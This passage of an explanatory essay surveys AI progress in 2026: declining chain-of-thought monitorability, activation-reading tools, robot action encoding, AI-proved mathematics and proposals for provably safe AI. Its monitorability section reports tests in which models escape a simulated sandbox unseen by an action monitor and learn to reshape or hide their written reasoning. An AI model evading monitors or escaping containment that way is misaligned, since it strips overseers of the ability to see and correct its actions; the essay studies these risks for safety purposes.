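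A milder version of the idea has reached commercial models. GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which feeds information from a later layer back to an earlier one before the model produces the next token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers and need less memory. Astra still writes out its reasoning on hard problems, though more briefly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply answers the fear that Astra is already a radical departure, but it doesn't rule out much more looping in later models.

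It is also unclear how much the loops matter. In September 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not made Astra harder to monitor. The company linked the decline to the model's ability to do tasks without writing anything down. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve this ability, as does lower perplexity, which means that a model predicts text better after its basic training. An architectural change could therefore make a model harder to monitor indirectly, and ordinary progress in training could do the same without any loops. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) raised the number of loops in two looped models from four to eight. The changes in monitorability that followed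 did not correlate significantly with the length of the written reasoning, so counting tokens is probably a poor way to measure what the loops do.

### How much harder monitoring became in 2026

AISI measured these trends in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) and found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

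*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the results of a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. The hardest that GPT-6 Astra could solve would take the same student about 40 minutes.

In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release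 version of Mythos with its safeguards off.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in specified ways and counted how often they complied. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express gives these rates:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

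In AISI's tests of a similar skill, models still had difficulty leaving a topic out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. This gives monitors an advantage on long tasks, at least for now.

Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something or to escape, so they measure what a model can do, not how often it does so unprompted. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. But a model that hides its reasoning better would draw fewer flags from a monitor that relies on reading it, so the lower count is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would have been for an older model.

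Researchers had expected something like this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile means of oversight, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

### Turning activations into text

If less of a model's reasoning appears in tokens, researchers can try to read its activations instead. Anthropic has developed natural language autoencoders for this purpose. One copy of Claude receives an activation and describes it in English. A second copy receives only the description and is trained to rebuild the original activation from it. Training rewards descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation close to the original.

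The second copy is necessary because nobody has a list of correct descriptions to compare with, but the check it provides is limited. Suppose the description is "the user is probably a doctor asking about a dose", and the rebuilt activation is very close to the original. The text must then contain much of the information in the activation, but it could still include a wrong detail that hardly affects the numbers, or wording that the second copy interprets differently from a human reader.

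An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the method's descriptions helped researchers trace this fault to particular training data. They could confirm that explanation by looking at the data, but a description of a hidden motive is harder to confirm.

A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, turns a layer's activations into a list of words for the concepts they represent. It estimates how small changes at that layer would affect the output, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result as one fixed linear formula for the layer. Some positions give very noisy estimates. An improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, groups similar activations, estimates a formula for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's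 reasoning more reliably.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim for a complete account of their mechanisms. It now prioritizes work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and use monitors that inspect activations directly.

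### Robot models and the size of a bin

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs movements. Developers usually build one from a language model that can already interpret pictures. That model produces tokens, but a motor needs a number, so the developers have to decide how to get numbers from the model.

The simplest method is to divide the range of each movement into bins and give each bin a token. Google DeepMind's RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA both use 256 bins. If a gripper can be anywhere along 1 metre, each bin is about 3.9 millimetres wide. Even if the model picks the right bin, a program that sends the gripper to the middle of that bin can miss the intended position by almost 2 millimetres. That is accurate enough to pick up a cup, but not to put a peg into a hole with 1 millimetre to spare.

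Rounding a joint angle can cause a larger error. With 256 bins over 180 degrees, each bin covers 0.7 degrees, or about 8.6 millimetres at the end of a 70-centimetre arm. Many models instead choose a small change in position at each step. If the gripper can move at most 5 centimetres either way per step, the bins are only 0.4 millimetres wide, and the model can use the camera to correct the remaining error at the next step.

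Speed is often the bigger problem. A two-armed robot may have to set 14 values 50 times a second, which takes 700 tokens per second of movement. The tokens are also poor training data. At 50 steps a second, an arm hardly moves between steps, so a model can predict most tokens correctly by repeating those from the previous step while learning little about the task.

### Compressing a movement

Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *FAST*, which compresses a whole stretch of movement before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, as the JPEG image format does. The transform describes a series of numbers as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, and the slow waves are enough to describe a smooth movement.

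Suppose a joint passes through positions 10, 11, 12 and 13. The transform turns these into about 23, −2.2, 0 and −0.2, and rounding gives 23, −2, 0 and 0. Half of the numbers are now zero, but reversing the transform still gives 10.2, 11.0, 12.0 and 12.8, each within 0.2 of the original position. A second step replaces common combinations, such as a run of zeros, with single tokens. For a two-armed robot folding shirts, this reduced the 700 tokens to about 53.

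The compression makes each token harder to interpret. With bins, a programmer can look up which joint a token moves and how far. A compressed token may describe part of a wave that affects a whole second of movement, so the programmer can apply a rule such as "never move beyond this point" only after decoding it.

### Flow matching

Other models avoid action tokens altogether. π0, a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers, as a diffusion policy does. In training, the program takes a random number z and an action a from a demonstration, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

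x = (1 − t)z + ta, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives x, t, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction a − z. When the robot is running, the program starts from a new random number and follows the predicted direction in short steps. If it starts at 0.8 and the network keeps predicting −0.5, ten steps that each add 0.1 times the prediction take it to 0.3. If people went left around an obstacle in some demonstrations and right in others, some starting numbers lead to the left and others to the right. An average of the two paths would hit the obstacle.

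The real model does this for all the joints and for many moments of the movement at once. It has no bins, so its remaining errors come from the network and from the limited number of steps.

### Speed, success and training cost

*FAST* compared compressed tokens with flow matching in versions of π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Both versions did about equally well on the tasks, but the token version needed as little as a fifth of the training. It was slower in use, taking about 0.75 seconds to produce one second of movement, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the flow version on the same graphics card. The flow version needs only ten passes through a small part of the network, while the token version has to run the full language model for each of 30 to 60 tokens. At the token version's rate, 700 uncompressed tokens would take roughly 10 seconds or more to produce one second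 of movement.

In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) changed OpenVLA one part at a time and tested it on simulated household tasks:

| Version of OpenVLA | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Bins, one token at a time | 76.5% |
| Bins, a chunk of actions all at once | 90.2% |
| Continuous outputs, plain regression | 95.3% |
| Continuous outputs, diffusion | 95.4% |

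Most of the improvement came from producing a chunk of actions at once instead of generating bins one at a time. Only about 5 percentage points came from replacing bins with continuous values. Plain regression, which predicts the action directly, did as well as the more elaborate diffusion method. With extra camera and joint readings, the regression version reached 97.1 per cent and produced actions 26 times as fast as the original.

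Developers can also combine the methods. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) trained the language model on compressed tokens and attached a flow-matching part that produces the movements. They stopped the flow-matching part from altering the language model during training, because the new part starts out untrained and can damage the language model's existing abilities, such as following instructions. The combined system trains quickly because it uses tokens, and it produces movements quickly because it uses flow matching.

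People supervising a robot can learn little from reading any of these outputs, but some models also produce words. π0.5, a 2025 successor to π0, first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement. A person or a program can reject a wrong subtask before the arm moves, but the words don't determine how hard the gripper will squeeze or what the elbow will hit. Those depend on the final motor commands, which a barrier-function filter can check whether they came from bins, compressed tokens or a flow.

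## The debate over capability: mathematics and code against robotics

In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Five days later, the testing company Artificial Analysis released results for nine leading language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that none got any laundry into the washing machine.

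A popular explanation for this gap is that AI advances fastest on checkable tasks, where a computer can easily and automatically check whether a result is correct. Lean can check a proof without human help, but a person usually has to judge whether a robot has tidied a kitchen properly. Other explanations put more weight on the shortage of robot data, the limits of robot hands, or the nature of physical skill.

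### Practising against a checker

Developers use checkable tasks to train language models by reinforcement learning. One common version works like this:

1. The model gets a problem and writes several attempts at it, say 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The checker can be Lean for a proof, a set of tests for a program, or a known answer for a calculation.
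3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive scores become more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely.
5. It moves on to the next problem.

Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can learn methods that no person has written down. But if all 16 attempts fail, every score in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 25 per cent chance of success on each attempt gets at least one right answer in 99 per cent of batches of 16. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, only 1.6 per cent of batches include a right answer.

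Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind turned about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean code for its AlphaProof system to practise on. For hard problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar ones and learned from those. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only 5 of the 609 contestants had solved. A separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth.

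### Wei's argument

The AI researcher Jason Wei generalised from such successes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and that training gets easier the more a task has these five properties:

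- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the checker at once.
- The checker's verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

A Lean proof has the first four, at least when the formal statement is right. Tidying a living room has few of them, because people disagree about what counts as tidy, each attempt takes minutes, and somebody has to mess the room up again before the next one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that to practise a task, an AI system needs an environment that it can reset, that allows many attempts, and that rewards success.

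Wei thinks the speed of these attempts is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. If Lean takes 10 seconds to check an attempt, a thousand computers can check 8.64 million attempts a day. If a robot needs two minutes to try a task and reset the objects, a hundred robots working nonstop can make 72,000 attempts a day, and the robots wear out.

Some tasks are harder to verify than to do. Wei's examples include an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose but would take years to test. People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or good tests.

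The law as stated is hard to refute, because if AI keeps failing at a checkable task, a defender can reply that the task isn't solvable, or isn't solvable yet. Wei does make one testable prediction, which is that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

### The mathematics of 2026

In July 2026, Alpöge and an Anthropic model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026), the counterexample is 216 characters long. To check it, a mathematician only has to calculate one determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Jazykový model vyvrátil desítky let starou matematickou doměnku* (2026), called it a problem that is very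 hard to solve but relatively easy to check.

The main results of the autumn were too long to check by hand in this way, so Lean became more important:

| Result | Released by | Date | Formal check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow | OpenAI | 8 September | Lean proof, which differs from the paper |
| Unique Games Conjecture, on the limits of approximate solutions | OpenAI | 6 October | Lean proof |
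| Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted | OpenAI | 26 October | Lean proof, a day after the model found the refutation |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, of Anthropic | 20 November | Lean proof, accepted by several independent checkers |
| VP ≠ VNP, on polynomials that are easy to define but hard to compute | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | 23 November | Two Lean proofs |
| Best possible exponent for multiplying matrices, 2.25 | OpenAI | 24 November | Main claims in Lean |

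The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest true-or-false formulas, like those SAT solvers work on, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that OpenAI also published an algorithm that counts solutions to these formulas faster than the hypothesis allowed. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

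There were many other successes. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) recounts that, for the October release of 722 papers, OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model used an average of three hours of computing per solution. One ranking put 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important in mathematics. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions that he has to add newly proved theorems every time he gives his talk about AI and mathematics.

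Most of those 722 papers had no Lean code, so the model evidently doesn't need Lean to check each step. It has also learned to write correct proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. This is evidence that skills can spread from tasks with an exact checker to similar tasks without one, though nobody knows how far.

The same proofs are often poor explanations. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof but gained little understanding from its 166 dense pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't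 measure whether a reader will learn anything from it. Wei's argument would therefore predict proofs that are correct but explain little.

People's understanding may catch up. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and in one version to 76,000. It also reports that leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof.

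### What general-purpose robots could do

In September 2026, the robotics company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that they had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives a success rate of 56 per cent.

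Robots can do much better on a single skill. Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a success rate of 99.1 per cent, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). If that rate applies to each garment and failures are independent, Memo would fold 30 garments without a mistake about 76 per cent of the time. Sunday Robotics doesn't yet consider any of Memo's other skills fully reliable.

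In the Artificial Analysis test, nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

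These results are hard to compare over time because every company uses its own rooms, objects and rules. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* shows that rankings can also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led one benchmark because it did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It did badly on tasks that needed precision, such as putting tubes into a rack.

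### Checkable and discrete are different things

Mathematics is discrete and housework is continuous, so it would be easy to conclude that AI is simply better at discrete tasks. The other two combinations help to separate the explanations:

| | A computer can score it cheaply | No cheap, reliable score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Discrete** | Proofs in Lean | Essays |
| **Continuous** | Walking in simulation | Household work |

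A simulator can score walking exactly by measuring how far the robot has gone and whether it has fallen over. It can also restart thousands of virtual robots at once. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more* describes how Figure used a digital copy of its robot to teach its robots to walk this way. Progress in running has been as abrupt as in mathematics. The fastest robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres, and a year later the winner took 8.86 seconds, which is faster than any human.

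AI has also succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins, another task with continuous outputs. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a prediction consists of coordinates for its atoms. In a 2020 contest, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 on a scale that measures how closely the predicted positions match those found in the laboratory. Continuous outputs did not prevent this success, because the score was clear and laboratories had already worked out about 170,000 structures that could be used for training. But each of those structures had required an experiment, so the success supports the data explanation as much as Wei's.

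Essays are an awkward case for Wei's argument. Language models could write fluent prose before developers trained them with checkable rewards, because they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. So a model can become competent without a checker. A checker seems to help it go beyond the examples it learned from, as AlphaProof did. It is hard to tell whether essays have improved as much as proofs since then, because nobody has a reliable way to score essays.

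### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts than a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is more recent, he thought, and seems hard because people are not very good at it.

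Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives a modern version of this argument in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). People are impressed when a robot does acrobatics, which are difficult for humans, but picking up a soda can is harder for a robot. Astra's results with number tiles and tubes also fit this pattern.

The paradox has held up well as a warning against human intuition, but its evolutionary explanation works less well within robotics. Animals walked on legs long before any had hands that could grasp, so by that explanation walking should be at least as hard to reproduce as grasping, yet robots learned to walk first. The limits of simulation explain this better, because a foot on hard ground makes a few simple contacts, while fingers on a towel make many that simulators model poorly.

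### The robot data gap

Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* notes that the largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, and that there is no comparable public dataset for robots. In 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train such a model. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Someone who reads 240 words a minute without stopping gets through about 170 million tokens a year, and would need nearly 120,000 years to read 20 trillion.

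The largest open set of robot demonstrations contains 3,500 hours of recordings, or about five months. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, or only about 11 years. The resulting model set a record on RoboCasa365, a test in simulated kitchens, with a success rate of 57.4 per cent.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, because an hour of reading and an hour of robot data don't contain the same kind of information. A camera and a set of joint sensors record far more numbers than a page of text, though most of them barely change from one moment to the next. Robots may also need less data of their own if they can learn from something else, and companies are trying several substitutes:

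- **Simulation** works for walking but less well for handling objects.
- **People** can record their own movements. Sunday's demonstrators wear gloves that match Memo's hands and cost about $200 to make.
- **Working robots** can collect data as they go. Ten thousand robots, each working eight hours a day, would record about 3,300 years of experience annually, so they would need 30 years to reach Goldberg's figure.

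Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls collecting data from working robots a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots need data before they can do enough useful work to collect it. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner.

The best evidence for the data explanation comes from Figure. The company trained a second model the same way as the first but without its large collection of human behaviour data, and success in the unfamiliar homes fell from 56 to 9 per cent. The first model had no new checker or better hand that could explain the difference.

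### Hands, wear and price

A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none has made them durable enough for heavy use. Durability is also a problem for wires. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A joint that bends every five seconds would reach that number in about three years.

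Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000).

If a robot can do a job under remote control but not on its own, its software is the limit rather than its body. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them, so software was the limit there. The robot in the Artificial Analysis test was simulated, so worn wires or expensive sensors can't have caused its failures. Hardware probably matters more for work that depends on touch, and for robots that have to run every day for years.

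### LeCun on predicting video

LeCun, who argued that a language model's errors multiply, explains the gap differently. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7,398 possible versions, since each of its 3,072 numbers can take 256 values. If a model instead predicts the average of the likely frames, the result is a blur.

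A model could predict the numbers one at a time, as it does with tokens, or use diffusion to generate one plausible frame instead of an average. LeCun's deeper objection is that most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable and irrelevant, so he favours models that predict a simplified description of the scene.

Robots built on video models can do well at real tasks, which is evidence against the view that predicting video is a dead end. *X-World* (2026) describes one that succeeded in 98 of 120 real trials with bowls, blocks and drawers, compared with 54 for π0.5, which builds on a vision-language model. The difference is too large to be due to chance in the trials, though retraining either model might change its score. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) also reports better results than π0.5 on real tasks, especially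 longer ones. LeCun may still be right that video is harder to predict, and video-based models struggle with situations outside their training data.

### Why a checker isn't enough

A good checker is not enough to make robots good at housework, even in simulation, where a program can score and reset every attempt. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated test based on 1,000 everyday activities, the best team scored only about 25 per cent. Robots do better on some other simulated tests. ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, gives a success rate of 89.4 per cent in simulation and about 12 per cent for household tasks in real conditions.

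Robotics may lag behind mathematics and code partly because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and an untrained robot gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It completes the chore in about one attempt in 27,000, so nearly every batch of attempts contains only failures and the robot learns nothing from it. Language models avoided this problem because they had learned so much from text that some of their early attempts at mathematics succeeded.

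Data therefore seems to get a system to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and a checker lets it improve from there. By 2025, both were available for mathematics and code but scarce for household robots. Sunday's laundry robot fits this account, since it first learned from people wearing gloves and then practised on a fleet of robots in the company's offices.

### Forecasts of physical work

According to Second Thoughts, many people in San Francisco's AI industry expect AI to take over intellectual work soon and physical work shortly afterwards. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years. Understanding AI, which interviewed many robotics experts, predicts that humanoids will need many years, and perhaps decades, to match human workers. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports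 that the audience at a robotics conference in China debated whether humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and the vast majority of the thousands present voted no.

The case for a short delay is that AI can now do much of the software work in robotics. In an experiment by Robocurve, the model Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With its original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then used OpenAI's coding agent to build better control tools, and with these Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes.

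Even with excellent software, robots still have to be manufactured. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before. If installations kept growing at that rate, the world would add about 11 million robots over the next ten years, compared with the more than 3 billion people who work today. Humanoid production could grow much faster from its small base, particularly if Gajewski is right about robots assembling robots. Without such growth, physical work would change more slowly than office work even if the software were already finished.

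## The debate over risk: proofs of safety, and digital against physical harm

In late 2026, AI systems are far better at mathematics and software than at physical work, so the danger they pose depends partly on how much harm software can do by itself. It also depends on whether people can use proofs, which have worked well in mathematics, to keep a powerful system from causing harm outside the computer.

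### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that safety-critical AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

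The warehouse robot's safety filter is a small example. Its world model is the braking equations, its specification is that the robot never hits a shelf, and it passes on only commands that the barrier-function proof permits. The planner suggesting those commands can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar arrangement for much more capable systems, whose proposals would take effect only after the verifier approved them.

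The world model is necessary because harm usually lies in the consequences of an output. A program can directly check that a chatbot's reply contains no DNA sequence from a given list. To check that nobody will fall ill because of the reply, it would need a model of what readers might do with it and of how the results would affect the body.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. For comparison, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. That history supports careful calculation more than proof, because bridge engineers estimate the loads and add a generous margin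 rather than prove that a bridge can never fall.

The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If a robot takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 96 per cent for an hour but only 42 per cent for a day. The robot may be much safer than that, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but the proof can't show it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. This helps only if the engineers use new observations to confirm that the model still fits.

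### The claim that proof is the only way

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Powerful chips would run only this software. An AI could write both the program and the proof, because a simple checker can confirm the proof no matter who wrote it.

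Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Their argument that only proof is enough starts from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the assumptions. Because a computer has finitely many states, there must then be some way to violate any safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently capable AI may well find it.

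The last step is doubtful, because a violation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a lock opens only when someone enters the right key of 128 binary digits. A burglar might guess the key, so it isn't strictly true that nobody without it can open the lock. But at a trillion guesses a second, trying half the keys would take about 5 billion billion years. Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that people rarely have a proof that guessing is the fastest method, and that a very capable AI might discover a faster one. Gödel's theorem also can't establish that a particular chip matches its description.

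Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect that AI would soon become much better at writing proofs, as the verification of the xv6 operating system shows. They also expected that researchers would extract what a neural network had learned and turn it into ordinary code that they could verify, and that people would generally deploy this code instead of the network. This part of their plan looks less promising, because the translation would probably require a complete account of how a network works, and Lindsey's December 2026 update moved the focus of Anthropic's interpretability team away from that goal.

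### Can a model capture a virus or a reader?

Critics of both proposals doubt that the symbols in a proof can match the world closely enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers list the threats that concern them and examine each one directly.

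The DNA synthesis machine shows how difficult the modelling could be. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, a computer might have to simulate much of the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and an illness can last for years.

Running a simulation also requires data about its starting state. In 2024, researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would be about a million times as large. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data and allow cautiously for the uncertainty.

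For a chatbot, the model used in a safety proof would have to include the people who read the chatbot's output. An authentic photograph with a false caption can mislead the public, so nobody can tell from the photograph alone whether it will do harm.

A correct proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the actual machine matches the design. The machine might have a faulty wire or a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering and responds by erasing its secret keys, but they say that proving it detects every possible attack is still an unsolved problem.

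### Cautious models and narrower guarantees

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a guarantee needs only an over-approximation, as with reachable sets, not an exact prediction. A checker could rule out infection without simulating an illness by rejecting every DNA sequence that might code for a protein able to get a virus into a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. The researchers would still have to prove that their test never misses such a protein, and the rule wouldn't cover poisons.

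A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay that defends the approach, called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both correct and useful. That criticism is too broad, because engineers already have such over-approximations for a simulated drone with 12 state variables, though nothing comparable exists for a human body or a society. The commenter also argued that a running system wouldn't need monitoring if its safety were really guaranteed. But the guarantee holds only in the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

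People can also choose properties that are easier to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. A rule against making listed DNA sequences is about strings of letters, so a proof about the machine's software could do much to show that the machine follows it. But the machine might still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

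Another reply is that the guarantee can be a probability. A limit of 1 per cent on the chance of failure may be good enough for a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a parcel. It is much less useful against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. With a limit of one in a billion, a million attempts would have at most a 0.1 per cent chance. But that limit would have to hold for the attacker's best attempt as well as the average one, and proving that involves much of the same difficulty of modelling.

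Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it applies to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative too, because deciding which threats matter requires a picture of how the world works.

The other argument is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because the defender's model has to cover every plan that could work, while the attacker's only has to be good enough for one plan, and the attacker may be able to try again after a failure.

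### What the helicopter's proofs covered

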